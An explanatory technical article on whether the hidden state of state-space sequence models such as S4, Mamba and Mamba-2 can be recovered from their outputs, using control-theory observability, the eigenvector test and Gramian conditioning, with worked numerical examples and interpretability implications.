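# Can a state-space model's hidden state be recovered from its outputs, and what does the answer mean for interpretability?

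## What are the hidden state and the outputs of a state-space model?

A state-space model describes how something changes over time using a hidden state, a list of numbers that carries forward whatever in the past still affects the future. Control engineers have used such models since around 1960, often for machines they can observe only through a few sensors. Since 2021, researchers have also built them into neural networks for text, sound and other sequences, as an alternative to the transformer, the design behind most large language models. A transformer keeps an entry for every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) and searches those entries at each step, so its memory grows with the text. A state-space layer updates a hidden state of fixed size at each token and keeps almost nothing else, so whatever it retains from earlier text has to be in that state.

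That makes the hidden state an obvious place to look in interpretability research, which tries to work out from a network's internal numbers why it behaves as it does. Control theory has an exact test for whether a system's outputs contain enough information to work out its hidden state. Engineers call a system observable when, with its inputs and matrices known, the outputs fit only one initial state. Applying this test to a language model takes some care, because "output" has several meanings there, and in the most common situation the state doesn't need to be worked out from the outputs.

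### The recurrence

Step by step, the model is two lines of arithmetic:

h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t

y_t = C h_t + D x_t

Here x_t is the input at step t, h_t the hidden state and y_t the output. The transition matrix A carries the old state forward. The write vector B sets which directions of the state an input goes into, and the read vector C sets which directions the output comes from. D sends the input to the output without going through the state, so anyone who knows the input can subtract D's contribution from the output.

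In the smallest possible case, every symbol is a single number, for example A = 0.5, B = 1, C = 2 and D = 0. If the state starts at 0 and the inputs are 4, 0 and 2, the state after the first step is 4 and the output is 8. The second input is 0, so the state halves to 2 and the output is 4. At the third step, the state is half of 2 plus the new input of 2, which makes 3, and the output is 6. The first input still contributes to the state, but it now accounts for only 1 of the 3.

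S4 and Mamba, two designs described below, do not learn this step-by-step A directly. They start from an equation in continuous time, h′(t) = A h(t) + B x(t), which gives the rate at which the state changes at each instant, and convert it into steps of length Δ. If the input stays constant during a step, solving the equation gives

Ā = exp(ΔA),  B̄ = (ΔA)⁻¹ (exp(ΔA) − I) ΔB

where the bar marks the step-by-step version and I is the identity matrix. With A = −1, a step of Δ = 0.1 keeps exp(−0.1) of the old state, about 90 percent, and a step of Δ = 2 keeps about 14 percent. For a given negative A, then, Δ works as a dial for forgetting. (Writers often drop the bar, and a bare A then means the step-by-step matrix unless Δ stands beside it.)

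Words in a text aren't spaced in time, so for text Δ is just a number learned in training. For recorded sound, Δ still represents a length of time. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, trained S4 to recognise spoken words from raw recordings with 98.3 percent accuracy. They then ran it on recordings at half the sampling rate, changing only Δ, and it was still 96.3 percent accurate.

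The conversion rule varies a little between models. Gu and colleagues used an approximation called the bilinear rule, which agrees with the exponential to three decimal places for A = −1 and Δ = 0.1. Mamba uses the exponential for A but replaces the formula for B̄ with the cruder ΔB, as Danielle and Paulo explain in a walk-through of the model on the forum LessWrong. In the same example, Mamba adds 0.1 times the input to the state, while the exact formula would add 0.095 times the input.

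### S4, Mamba and Mamba-2

A network represents each token as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. S4 treats each position in that vector as a separate channel and gives each channel its own small state-space model, which takes in one number and outputs one number at each step. A linear layer then mixes the channels. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022) contrasts this design with its own S5 layer, which uses a single larger state-space model that takes in and outputs all the channels together.

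S4 is time-invariant, meaning it uses the same A, B and C at every step. An input from k steps ago therefore always has the same weight in the output, C Aᵏ B. During training, S4 can compute its outputs from these weights without forming the hidden state, which is a large part of why it was practical. The starting value of A also matters a great deal. Gu and colleagues start from the HiPPO matrix, which was derived in earlier theoretical work so that the state would store the history of its input. In a predecessor of S4, replacing a random A with HiPPO had raised accuracy from 60 to 98 percent on a standard image task, with each image fed in as a sequence.

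Fixed weights are a poor fit for text, where some tokens matter and others are filler. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, tested this with a copying task in which the tokens to remember sit at random positions among irrelevant ones. In a plain network without gates, S4 scored 18.3 percent. A layer that computed its step size, write vector and read vector from the current token scored 97.0. Layers of this second kind are called selective, and they are the core of Mamba. For one channel, with i numbering the components of its state, the equations are

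h_{t,i} = exp(Δ_t A_i) h_{t−1,i} + Δ_t B_{t,i} x_t

y_t = Σ_i C_{t,i} h_{t,i} + D x_t

A itself does not depend on the token. It is diagonal, so each component of the state, called a mode, has its own decay rate and does not feed into the others. *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes a channel as a bank of modes that the layer writes and reads on a schedule set by the tokens. All channels in a layer share B_t and C_t, but Δ_t can differ between channels.

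Every A_i is negative and every Δ_t is positive, so the decay factor always lies between 0 and 1. In the version for text, Gu and Dao start training with A_i running from −1 to −16 and with step sizes centred between 0.001 and 0.1. At a step size of 0.001, the slowest mode (A_i = −1) takes nearly 700 tokens to lose half its content, while at 0.1 the fastest mode (A_i = −16) loses four fifths of its content at every token. The current token then raises or lowers Δ_t. A very large Δ_t erases the state and replaces it with input from that token, while a Δ_t near zero leaves the state almost unchanged.

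The same two authors simplified the transition further about half a year later. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, introduced Mamba-2, which bundles channels into heads, typically 64 or 128 channels wide, and gives each head just one decay number a_t per step. The state of a head is a matrix:

H_t = a_t H_{t−1} + x_t B_tᵀ

y_t = H_t C_t

Here x_t is a vector with one entry per channel, B_t includes the step size, and we omit the skip term D. H_t has one row per channel and N columns. Suppose a head has two channels and two columns, and a token has x = (3, 1) and write vector (1, 0). The layer adds (3, 1) to the first column of H. If H was all zeros before this token, a read vector of (1, 0) returns (3, 1), but a read vector of (0, 1) returns (0, 0) even though the state contains (3, 1).

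Over a longer text, the readout is a sum over all earlier tokens, with each earlier x_s scaled by the decay since step s and by the overlap between its write vector B_s and the current read vector C_t. This is close to what attention does in a transformer, hence the paper's title. Dao and Gu acknowledge that using a single decay number slightly reduces what the layer can express, but it makes the core computation two to eight times faster and allows a much bigger state.

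### How big the state is, and who uses it

Mamba has N = 16 numbers of state per channel. Its 2.8-billion-parameter version has 5,120 channels in each layer, or about 82,000 numbers per layer. Mamba-2 raised N to 128. Menezes and Kyrillidis (2026), in *GHOST*, say this increased the state of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from roughly 12 MB to 100 MB. Shang, Cao and Han (2026), in *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression*, list 48 layers of 64 heads for that model. With 64 rows and 128 columns per head, the state contains about 25 million numbers at four bytes each, which matches the 100 MB figure. The state stays the same size however many tokens the model processes. Both designs also store the last few inputs for a short convolution, in a comparatively small buffer.

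Current open models mostly combine recurrent layers with attention. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter hybrid with the same design as Nemotron 3 Super, and the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) identifies Super's recurrent layers as Mamba-2. Kahawatungu's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, released in August 2026, also has Mamba-2 layers. N is 128 and the heads have the same shape in both Ultra and the 30-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), although Ultra has 256 heads per Mamba layer and the smaller model has 64.

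Alibaba's Qwen models use a related layer called Gated DeltaNet. It also keeps a matrix state, but before writing new content in a given direction, it removes part of what the state already holds in that direction. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) studied these layers in Qwen3.5. The open-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next still uses them and, according to Diario TI's *Alibaba lleva a producción un modelo multimodal de pesos abiertos*, previews the architecture of Qwen4.

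### Three meanings of "output"

Several steps separate y_t from the text a model generates, so it helps to name three outputs separately. The *layer readout* is y_t, the numbers that come directly from the state. The *block output* is what the rest of the network receives. To produce it, the block multiplies the readout by a gate computed from the current token, rescales it, projects it to the network's normal width and adds it to the token's running representation. The *text output* is the token the network selects after turning the last block's result into a score for every entry in its vocabulary.

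Research papers use the letter y for different quantities. Menezes and Kyrillidis use it for the readout before the gate, Bhattacharya uses it for the readout after the gate, and *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) uses y, z and o for the successive stages inside a block. The claim that "the outputs determine the state" can therefore be true for one of these quantities and false for another.

One Mamba layer of Nemotron 3 Ultra has 256 heads, each with a state of 64 rows and 128 columns, for a total of about 2.1 million numbers. At each token, the layer's readout has 16,384 numbers, one for every 128 in the state, and the block output has 8,192. The text output is one token from a vocabulary of about 131,000, which carries at most 17 bits. These figures for text assume Ultra shares the tokenizer that the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* lists for the Nemotron family. An observer who sees the scores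 for every possible token gets much more information than one who sees only the chosen token. But no output supplies nearly as many numbers in one step as the state contains, so any recovery has to combine many steps.

### When there is something to recover

Someone who has the weights and every token from the start can compute the hidden state by running the model, so they don't need to recover it from the outputs. This takes some programming, because fast implementations avoid writing the state to main memory, but researchers do it routinely. Shang and colleagues recomputed the states of Mamba-2 models from the equations and matched the models' own values to within about two parts in a million.

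Determining the state requires the weights as well as the tokens. In the one-number example, doubling B to 2 and halving C to 1 doubles the state but leaves every output unchanged. More generally, Gu and colleagues prove that for any invertible matrix V, the system V⁻¹AV, V⁻¹B, CV turns inputs into the same outputs as A, B, C. An observer who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell which of these systems is running, and so cannot determine the numbers in the state.

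If we have the weights, we need to recover the state from the outputs only when earlier inputs are missing, for example because a log begins in the middle of a conversation. If the missing inputs left the one-number model with a state h_0 of 8, the inputs 4, 0, 2 produce the outputs 16, 8, 8 instead of the earlier 8, 4, 6. The first output is enough to recover h_0, because 2 × (0.5 × h_0 + 4) equals 16 only if h_0 is 8. We can then compute every later state by running the model forward. The recovered state doesn't tell us what the missing text was, because different inputs can produce the same state. Starting from a state of 0, for example, the inputs 4 and then 0 lead to a state of 2, and so do the inputs 0 and then 2.

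The starting state can be unknown even when no text is missing. Gu and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, but the equations don't require this. A developer can train the starting state like any other weight, or save the state after a long prompt and load it into a new session. Dao and Gu pass states from one processor to the next so that each can work on its own part of a long sequence. People can also change a state in place, as Young did to steer which words a Qwen model produced. In all of these cases, rerunning the visible tokens from zero gives the wrong state, and an observer without access to the memory would have to infer the right one from the outputs.

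Observability is also useful when the full state is known. Two teams (Menezes and Kyrillidis; Shang and colleagues) could compute the complete states of the Mamba-2 models they worked on and wanted to shrink those states. To decide what to cut, both teams estimated how strongly inputs drive each part of the state and how strongly each part affects the readout. If a direction in the state has little effect on the readout, the layer's outputs barely depend on it, which also makes it hard for an outsider to recover. This is probably the more useful side of the theory for interpretability, because researchers who study open models usually have the weights and the tokens but lack a way to tell which of the state's two million numbers are worth their attention.

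## When do the outputs determine the hidden state?

If a log starts mid-conversation and the layer is time-invariant, like S4, finding the state left by the missing text means solving a set of linear equations. The layer is observable if those equations have only one solution. Rudolf Kalman introduced observability in *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960) to address the problem of using measurable state variables to reconstruct the unmeasurable ones in as few steps as possible.

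### From outputs to equations

Let y_0 be the first output in the log, and let h_0 now mean the state from which the layer read it, with the first input x_0 already added. Running the recurrence forward from there gives

y_k = C Aᵏ h_0 + (C Aᵏ⁻¹ B x_1 + … + C B x_k) + D x_k

Only the first term contains h_0. The observer can compute the rest from the matrices and the inputs, subtract it, and work with the remainder:

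ỹ_k = C Aᵏ h_0

If the state has n numbers, the first n of these equations stack up into

(ỹ_0, ỹ_1, …, ỹ_{n−1}) = O h_0,  with O = [C; CA; …; C Aⁿ⁻¹]

where each semicolon starts a new block of rows. O is the observability matrix, and it has one column for each number in the state.

Take a layer with two modes and A = diag(0.9, 0.5), so that the first mode keeps 90 percent of its content at each step and the second keeps half. The read vector C = (1, 1) adds the two together. If the inputs are zero and the outputs are 3 and then 2.3, the equations are

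h_1 + h_2 = 3

0.9 h_1 + 0.5 h_2 = 2.3

where the subscripts now number the modes. Subtracting half of the first equation from the second leaves 0.4 h_1 = 0.8, so the state is (2, 1). One output alone could not have separated the modes. Two outputs can, because the modes fade at different rates.

The textbook chapter *Controllability and Observability* gives the general argument. The stacked equations always have a solution because the true state produced the outputs. If two states h and h′ both fit, then O(h − h′) = 0. When the columns of O are linearly independent, this forces h = h′. When they are dependent, some nonzero v satisfies Ov = 0, so h_0 + v fits the outputs as well as h_0 does. The system is therefore observable exactly when O has full column rank n.

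B and D do not appear in O. They affect what the observer has to subtract from the outputs, but not whether the remainder determines h_0. The choice of inputs therefore makes no difference either. If part of a fixed linear layer's state can't be recovered from its outputs, changing the prompt won't make it recoverable.

Observing the outputs for more than n steps doesn't help. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, Aⁿ is always a linear combination of I, A, …, Aⁿ⁻¹, so every further row of equations is a combination of rows already in O. In the two-mode layer, A² = 1.4A − 0.45I, so the third output has to be 1.4 × 2.3 − 0.45 × 3 = 1.87, which the observer could have predicted from the first two without knowing the state. Fewer than n steps may be enough if the layer outputs several numbers per step, but a channel with 16 modes and one output needs all 16 steps.

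### Two ways to fail

If both modes instead have the same decay, A = diag(0.9, 0.9), and C is still (1, 1), the second equation becomes 0.9 times the first, and the rank of O falls to 1. The states (2, 1), (3, 0) and (0, 3) all produce the outputs 3, 2.7, 2.43 and so on. They differ by multiples of (1, −1), a direction in which the two modes cancel in the output at every step.

The other way recovery can fail is that C doesn't read one of the modes. With the original A and C = (1, 0), the state (2, 1) produces the outputs 2, 1.8, 1.62, which would be the same for any value of the second mode.

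For a diagonal A and a single output, the rank test can fail only in these two ways, because the determinant of O is the product of all the entries of C and the differences λ_j − λ_i between every pair of decay factors. *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems* (Gilbert, 1963) uses the product of differences, called the Vandermonde determinant, to prove the rank test for systems whose decay factors are all distinct. In the first example, the determinant of O is 1 × 1 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −0.4. With decay factors of 0.9 and 0.899, it would be −0.001. The layer would still pass the test, but an error in the second output would be a thousand times larger in the recovered state, which is a serious problem for S4.

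### The unobservable subspace

When the test fails, the outputs still determine h_0 up to the addition of a vector in the unobservable subspace. This subspace consists of the vectors v with Ov = 0, which are those that C, CA, CA² and so on all map to zero. Its dimension is n minus the rank of O.

Any part of the state that starts in the unobservable subspace stays there as A is applied. If v is unobservable, then C Aᵏ(Av) = C Aᵏ⁺¹v = 0 for every k, so Av is unobservable too. Watching the outputs for longer therefore cannot reveal that part of the state.

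A hidden part of the state can still depend on a visible part. In one of the textbook's examples, A = [1 0; 1 1] and C = (1, 0). The first number in the state never changes, and at each step the layer adds it to the second, which therefore keeps a running total. The output is always the first number. The total may grow very large, but nobody can work out its starting value from the output.

Reading the total instead, with C = (0, 1), makes the whole state observable. The first output is the total, and the increase at the next step is the first number. A component that C doesn't read directly can therefore still affect the output through another component. With a diagonal A, no mode affects any other, so a fixed layer's state is observable only if C reads every mode directly.

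When the test fails, the outputs can still determine some weighted sums of the state's components. In the equal-decay example, they determine h_1 + h_2 but neither h_1 nor h_2, so asking only about individual components can be misleading. In general, the outputs determine a weighted sum w·h_0 exactly when w is a linear combination of the rows of O, because those are the only weights for which adding an unobservable vector to h_0 never changes the sum. *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests for functional observability and output controllability* (Montanari, Duan and Motter, 2024) studies this weaker property, called functional observability, which concerns estimating part of the state when it may be impossible to recover the whole.

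The weaker property is often the one that matters in interpretability. Researchers commonly train a linear probe, a classifier that predicts something about the text from a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers. If those weights are not a linear combination of the rows of O, two states can produce identical outputs but get different probe scores, so the outputs alone don't determine the score.

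### The eigenvector test

The rank of O gives little idea of why a system fails to be observable, but a second test, which uses the eigenvectors of A, gives a better one. An eigenvector of A is a nonzero vector v that A only rescales, so Av = λv, where λ is its eigenvalue. In a diagonal layer, each mode is an eigenvector and its decay factor is the eigenvalue. The system is observable exactly when C does not map any eigenvector of A to zero.

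If v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue λ and Cv = 0, then C Aᵏv = λᵏCv = 0 for every k, so v is unobservable. Conversely, suppose the unobservable subspace contains a nonzero vector. A maps this subspace into itself, so A has an eigenvector in it (possibly one with complex entries), and C maps that eigenvector to zero because it maps the whole subspace to zero. An equivalent test, convenient for computers, is to stack λI − A on top of C and check that the resulting matrix has rank n for every eigenvalue λ of A.

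The test covers every eigenvector, including combinations of eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue, which are easy to miss. With A = diag(0.9, 0.9) and C = (1, 1), C maps the eigenvectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1, but it maps their difference, (1, −1), which is also an eigenvector, to zero. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) gives the general condition in its controllability form. For observability, if q modes of a diagonal system share a decay rate, the corresponding columns of C must be linearly independent, which requires at least q outputs. This is hard to satisfy in Mamba-2, where a whole head shares one decay number, though the read vector there changes from token to token.

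A system with a repeated eigenvalue can still be observable when one component feeds into another. The matrix A = [0.9 1; 0 0.9] has 0.9 as a double eigenvalue, but all its eigenvectors are multiples of (1, 0). C = (1, 1) doesn't map any of them to zero, so the system is observable.

Converting a continuous-time system into discrete steps can also make two different modes identical. If two eigenvalues have the same real part and their imaginary parts differ by a multiple of 2π/Δ, then exp(ΔA) multiplies both modes by the same factor at each step. Kalman derived this condition for controllability in a 1960 paper, and it also applies to observability. Only modes that oscillate can coincide in this way, so it can't happen in the text version of Mamba, where every A_i is a negative real number. Nor can it happen under the bilinear rule that S4 uses, which always gives different eigenvalues different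 factors.

The eigenvector test is usually named after Vasile Popov, Vitold Belevitch and Malo Hautus, who published versions of it between 1966 and 1969. Gilbert had already covered the case of distinct eigenvalues, where the test amounts to checking that C has no zero column when the state is written in terms of modes. In *Lectures on Controllability and Observability* (1968), Kalman credits the controllability version to W. Hahn.

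### The first state and the current state

So far the aim has been to recover h_0 from later outputs. Someone monitoring a running model would more often want to recover the current state from the outputs up to now. Control theorists call a system constructible if its past inputs and outputs determine its current state. Kalman notes in his lectures that older papers, beginning with one of his own from 1960, called this property "observability".

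Anyone who can recover h_0 can run the model forward to the present, so an observable system is always constructible, but the converse can fail. Suppose two candidates for h_0 fit all the outputs and differ by an unobservable v. After t steps, the corresponding states differ by Aᵗv. If A eventually maps v to zero, the observer knows the current state without knowing h_0. This happens in a layer with A = diag(0.9, 0) and C = (1, 0). Each step replaces the second component with the latest input times that component's entry in B, so the observer knows its current value even though the outputs don't depend on its initial value.

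If A is invertible, it cannot map a nonzero vector to zero, and the two properties are equivalent. Matrix exponentials are always invertible, so this holds for any layer that uses exp(ΔA) with fixed matrices. It also holds under S4's bilinear rule, unless the continuous-time A has −2/Δ as an eigenvalue.

In practice, the current state is much easier to recover than the initial one. An observer can start from any guess, even zero, and run the model on the true inputs. After t steps, the error is Aᵗ times the initial error, so if all the modes decay, the error fades without the observer looking at any outputs. With a decay factor of 0.9, it falls below 1 percent of its initial size after 44 steps. For the slowest mode in a freshly initialised Mamba, the same reduction would take about 4,600 tokens. A system is called detectable if every unobservable direction decays in this way. For a log that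 begins mid-conversation, the outputs matter mainly for recovering what the missing text left in the slow modes and for estimating the state near the start of the log.

### What the inputs can reach

Controllability is the input-side counterpart of observability. From a zero state, inputs can drive the system only to linear combinations of the columns of B, AB, A²B and so on. The system is controllable if these combinations include every possible state, or equivalently if the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n. (Some textbooks call this reachability, and keep "controllable" for states that inputs can drive to zero. The two agree when A is invertible.) The transpose of [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] is the observability matrix of a system with Aᵀ in place of A and Bᵀ in place of C. Every theorem about one property therefore has a corresponding theorem about the other, which control theorists call duality.

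Controllability matters for recovery because the hidden state of a trained layer is usually not arbitrary. Consider again two modes with decay 0.9 and C = (1, 1), and let B = (1, 1). If the state starts at zero, both modes always contain the same number. The direction (1, −1) is unobservable, but the inputs never move the state in that direction. An observer who knows that the state started at zero can therefore recover it, because each mode is half the output. The rank test checks whether the outputs distinguish all possible states. If the beginning of a log is missing, the outputs only need to distinguish the states that the missing inputs could have produced.

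Combining the two properties divides the state into four parts. In the following layer each part is a single mode:

| Mode | Decay | Entry in B | Entry in C | Can inputs reach it? | Does it show in the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | no | no |

An input from k steps ago has weight C Aᵏ B = 0.9ᵏ in the output, and only mode 1 contributes to that weight. If both start from a zero state, this layer and a layer with only mode 1 give the same outputs for every input.

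Kalman proved in 1963 that every linear system divides up in this way after a suitable change of coordinates, and that input-output behaviour from a zero start identifies only the part that is both controllable and observable. The division is often hard to see in the original matrices. One of Kalman's examples has four state variables and no visible pattern, but a change of coordinates separates it into one variable of each kind. Another is a small electrical circuit with a matched coil and capacitor. The applied voltage drives the sum of the coil's magnetic flux and the capacitor's charge, but this sum has no effect on the current flowing into the circuit. Their difference does affect the current, but the voltage can't change it. If the circuit starts at rest, it therefore responds to voltage exactly like a plain resistor, even though it stores energy that can't be detected by measuring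 the current.

Gilbert presented a similar four-part division at the same symposium in November 1962, and Kalman acknowledged that Gilbert's work came first and helped establish the theorem. Gilbert also warned engineers not to forget the hidden parts, because if those parts grow large, effects that the linear equations leave out may become important.

For a language model, mode 2 is the main concern because it holds content that enters the state from text but never appears in the output. Modes 3 and 4 stay at zero if the state starts at zero. A trained starting state or a direct edit can make them nonzero, and an observer could then recover the content of mode 3 but not of mode 4.

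Language models also stack many layers. Gilbert proves that when one system feeds another, the pair can be observable from the final output only if each is observable by itself, but that this condition isn't sufficient. For example, let the first layer have one mode with decay 0.9 and pass its content on unchanged, and let the second have A = 0.5, B = 1, C = −4 and D = 9. Each layer is observable on its own. Suppose the first state is 1, the second is 2.25, and no new input arrives. The second layer's output is −4 × 2.25 + 9 × 1 = 0. At the next step the states are 0.9 and 2.025, and the output is still zero, as it is at every later step. Real networks have nonlinear operations between layers, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but it is a good reason not to assume that a stack is observable because every layer in it is.

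### Nonlinear recurrent networks

Researchers had asked the same question about neural networks long before S4. In older recurrent networks, each update also passes through a nonlinear function σ, such as the logistic curve, which squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

h_t = σ(A h_{t−1} + B x_t),  y_t = C h_t

Albertini and Sontag (1992), in *State Observability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked out when such a network is observable, meaning that for any two different starting states, some sequence of inputs leads to different outputs. They assume that σ is sufficiently nonlinear (the logistic curve qualifies), that every unit receives some input, and that no two units have the same input weights or exactly opposite ones. Under these assumptions, the network is observable exactly when no nonzero vector is in the kernels of both A and C, and every group of units that C doesn't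 read influences at least one unit outside the group.

A network passes this test whenever A and C pass the linear one, and it can also pass when they fail. With A = diag(0.9, 0.9), C = (1, 1) and B = (1, 2), changing the linear layer's state along (1, −1) never changes its output, but a network with the same matrices and a logistic curve has no such hidden direction. The inputs push the two units onto different parts of the curve, where equal and opposite differences no longer cancel for every input.

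Unlike in the linear case, observability now also depends on B. Albertini and Sontag construct networks with B = 0 that are not observable even though A and C pass the linear test, and replacing B with one that meets their assumptions makes the same networks observable. They also cite their earlier result that input-output behaviour from a zero initial state determines the matrices of a suitable nonlinear network up to a small number of symmetries. For a linear system, it determines them only up to an invertible change of coordinates.

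## Do S4's layers pass the test, and is passing enough?

The original S4 starts from a transition matrix that isn't diagonal, which makes its observability awkward to check by hand. *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models* (Gu, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) introduced S4D, a later version with a diagonal matrix, and found it about as accurate as S4 on most tasks. The paper also notes that almost every matrix has a diagonal form if complex entries are allowed. Changing coordinates doesn't affect whether a system is observable, so the yes-or-no answer for diagonal layers also applies to nearly all the others.

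### A matrix of powers

Take one S4D channel with n modes, decay factors λ_1, …, λ_n and read vector C = (c_1, …, c_n). Applying A k times multiplies mode i by λ_iᵏ, so row k of the observability matrix is (c_1 λ_1ᵏ, …, c_n λ_nᵏ). Each column has its own factor c_i, which we can pull out:

O = V diag(c_1, …, c_n),  V_{k,i} = λ_iᵏ for k = 0, …, n−1

V is a Vandermonde matrix. With three modes, its rows are (1, 1, 1), (λ_1, λ_2, λ_3) and (λ_1², λ_2², λ_3²). During training, S4D multiplies by a longer version of V to compute the weight of each past input in the output.

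The determinant of V is the product given earlier of the differences between decay factors, so V is invertible exactly when the decay factors all differ. The other matrix factor is invertible exactly when no entry of C is zero. The channel passes the test when both conditions hold.

S4D draws the starting values of C at random from a continuous distribution, so the probability that any of them is exactly zero is zero. Nothing in particular about training would make two decay factors exactly equal. Andrieu, Bernard and colleagues (2026), in *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models*, rely on a similar rank condition on the write side and note that almost any linear system satisfies it. The original S4 also passes for almost any C, because its starting matrix has distinct eigenvalues −1, −2, …, −N.

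A computed rank is weaker evidence than this argument, though, because slight rounding errors can give a matrix full column rank, as Gracyk (2025) warns in *Observability conditions for neural state-space models*.

### Modes that merge when sampled

S4 sets the starting values of A by formula, so we have to check them for the sampling exception described earlier rather than rely on random draws to avoid it. Under exp(ΔA), modes with the same decay rate merge if their frequencies (the imaginary parts of their entries in A) differ by a multiple of 2π/Δ, because one mode then makes a whole number of extra turns per step.

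S4D's two main oscillating initialisations give every mode the same real part, −1/2, so every pair of modes meets the half of the merging condition that concerns real parts. The table shows the formulas' results for a state of 64 real numbers, which S4D stores as 32 complex modes.

| Initialisation | Entry n of A | Smallest Δ at which modes can merge |
|---|---|---|
| S4D-Lin | −1/2 + iπn | 0.032 |
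| S4D-Inv | −1/2 + i(N/π)(N/(2n+1) − 1) | 0.0024 |
| S4D-Real | −(n+1) | never |

Step sizes start between 0.001 and 0.1, so modes can merge within the normal range. At Δ = 0.1, for instance, S4D-Lin's modes 5 and 25 become identical because their frequencies differ by 20π. Exact merging happens only at isolated values of Δ. A randomly drawn step size will almost surely avoid these values, but it can easily be close to one. At Δ = 0.099, modes 5 and 25 differ by only 0.06 radians of rotation per step, compared with 0.31 for neighbouring modes such as 5 and 6.

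Solozabal, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models*, give a simple safe rule that the step size Δ times every frequency should stay below π. With step sizes drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale, about a quarter of S4D-Lin channels and about four fifths of S4D-Inv channels break this rule at initialization. S4's default bilinear conversion never merges modes, and S4D can use either that or zero-order hold. Gu and colleagues found no noticeable difference in accuracy between the two in their S4D experiments.

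S4D-Lin also fails the test at the start of training, but for a different and harmless reason. Complex modes of a real system come in conjugate pairs, and S4D stores one mode from each pair and reads twice the real part. Mode 0 has zero frequency, so it is its own conjugate. The layer still stores a real and an imaginary part for it, but the output depends on only one combination of the two. Since every entry of B starts at 1, inputs affect only the real part. If the state started at zero, the imaginary part stays at zero, so an observer who knows the starting state loses no information.

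### How errors in the outputs grow

Real outputs contain errors, if only because computers round numbers. Suppose the observer has T outputs, each equal to C Aᵏ h_0 plus an independent error of typical size s. The standard estimate of h_0 is the one that minimises the sum of squared mismatches, and its accuracy depends on the observability Gramian

W = OᵀO = Σ_k (Aᵀ)ᵏ Cᵀ C Aᵏ

where O now has one row for each output. For any state h, the number hᵀWh is the sum of the squares of the outputs that h produces when no further input arrives, which engineers call its output energy. If the modes decay and the outputs continue forever, the sum converges. Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, compute it for state-space layers by solving W = CᵀC + AᵀWA. This equation splits the energy into the first output's share and the share of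 everything after it. For real modes the solution is W_ij = c_i c_j / (1 − λ_i λ_j).

An eigenvector of W is a direction in the state, and its eigenvalue μ is the output energy of a state of length 1 in that direction. The error of the recovered state in that direction has typical size s/√μ. If the smallest eigenvalue is zero, its direction is unobservable, however precise the outputs are. If it is positive but tiny, the layer passes the rank test, but small errors in the outputs become large errors in the state. The condition number of O is the square root of the ratio of W's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, which is also the ratio of the typical error in the worst direction to that in the best.

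Take two slow modes with decay factors 0.99 and 0.98, and C = (1, 1). The state (2, 1) produces the outputs 3 and 2.96. Solving the two equations for a general pair of output errors e_0 and e_1 gives these errors in the state:

error in h_1 = 100 e_1 − 98 e_0

error in h_2 = 99 e_0 − 100 e_1

If the observer measures 3.007 and 2.953 instead, a combined output error of 0.01, the recovered state is (0.61, 2.39). This differs from the true state by almost 2, and the true state's length is 2.2. The condition number is about 390. Rounding alone can cause much of this error. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, 2.96 rounds to 2.953125. Even with the first output exactly right, the recovered state becomes (1.31, 1.69).

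Observing more outputs helps a lot, even though the rank was already full after two. The hard direction is (1, −1), where the two modes initially cancel. The output is 0 at first and 0.01 at the next step, but it keeps growing for about 69 steps as the gap between the modes widens. By then the first mode has decayed to half its initial value and the second to a quarter.

| Number of outputs | Condition number of O | State error in the worst direction, for errors of 0.01 in each output |
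|---|---|---|
| 2 | 390 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 69 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.011 |
| unlimited | 6 | 0.007 |

The Gramian also shows how well the outputs determine a single weighted sum of the state, such as the score of a linear probe. For weights w, the typical error in the sum is s√(wᵀW⁻¹w). Two outputs determine h_1 + h_2 to within about 0.01, because that sum is the first output, but determine h_1 − h_2 only to within 2.8. A large condition number therefore doesn't prevent accurate recovery of every probe's score.

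### Sixteen real modes

With more modes, waiting no longer rescues the observer. The calculation is neatest in continuous time, where mode i decays as exp(−a_i t) and the Gramian has the entries

W_ij = ∫ c_i c_j exp(−(a_i + a_j)t) dt = c_i c_j / (a_i + a_j)

with the integral running from zero to infinity. If the decay rates are 1, 2, …, N and C is all ones, the entries are 1/(i + j). This is almost the Hilbert matrix, whose entries are 1/(i + j − 1) and which numerical analysts use as a standard example of a matrix that is invertible in theory and very hard to invert in practice.

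| Modes | Condition number of W | Its square root |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 6 |
| 4 | 46,000 | 210 |
| 8 | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁵ |
| 16 | 8 × 10²² | 3 × 10¹¹ |

The first row matches the unlimited case above because decay factors of 0.99 and 0.98 correspond to decay rates in a ratio of almost exactly 1 to 2. After that, each extra mode multiplies the condition number of W by roughly 34, or (1 + √2)⁴, which is also the growth rate for the Hilbert matrix. *The Hausdorff Moment Problem in the light of ill-posedness of type I* (2021) gives a bound proportional to exp(1.763n) for a triangular factor of the inverse Hilbert matrix, and squaring that bound gives the same factor of about 34 per dimension.

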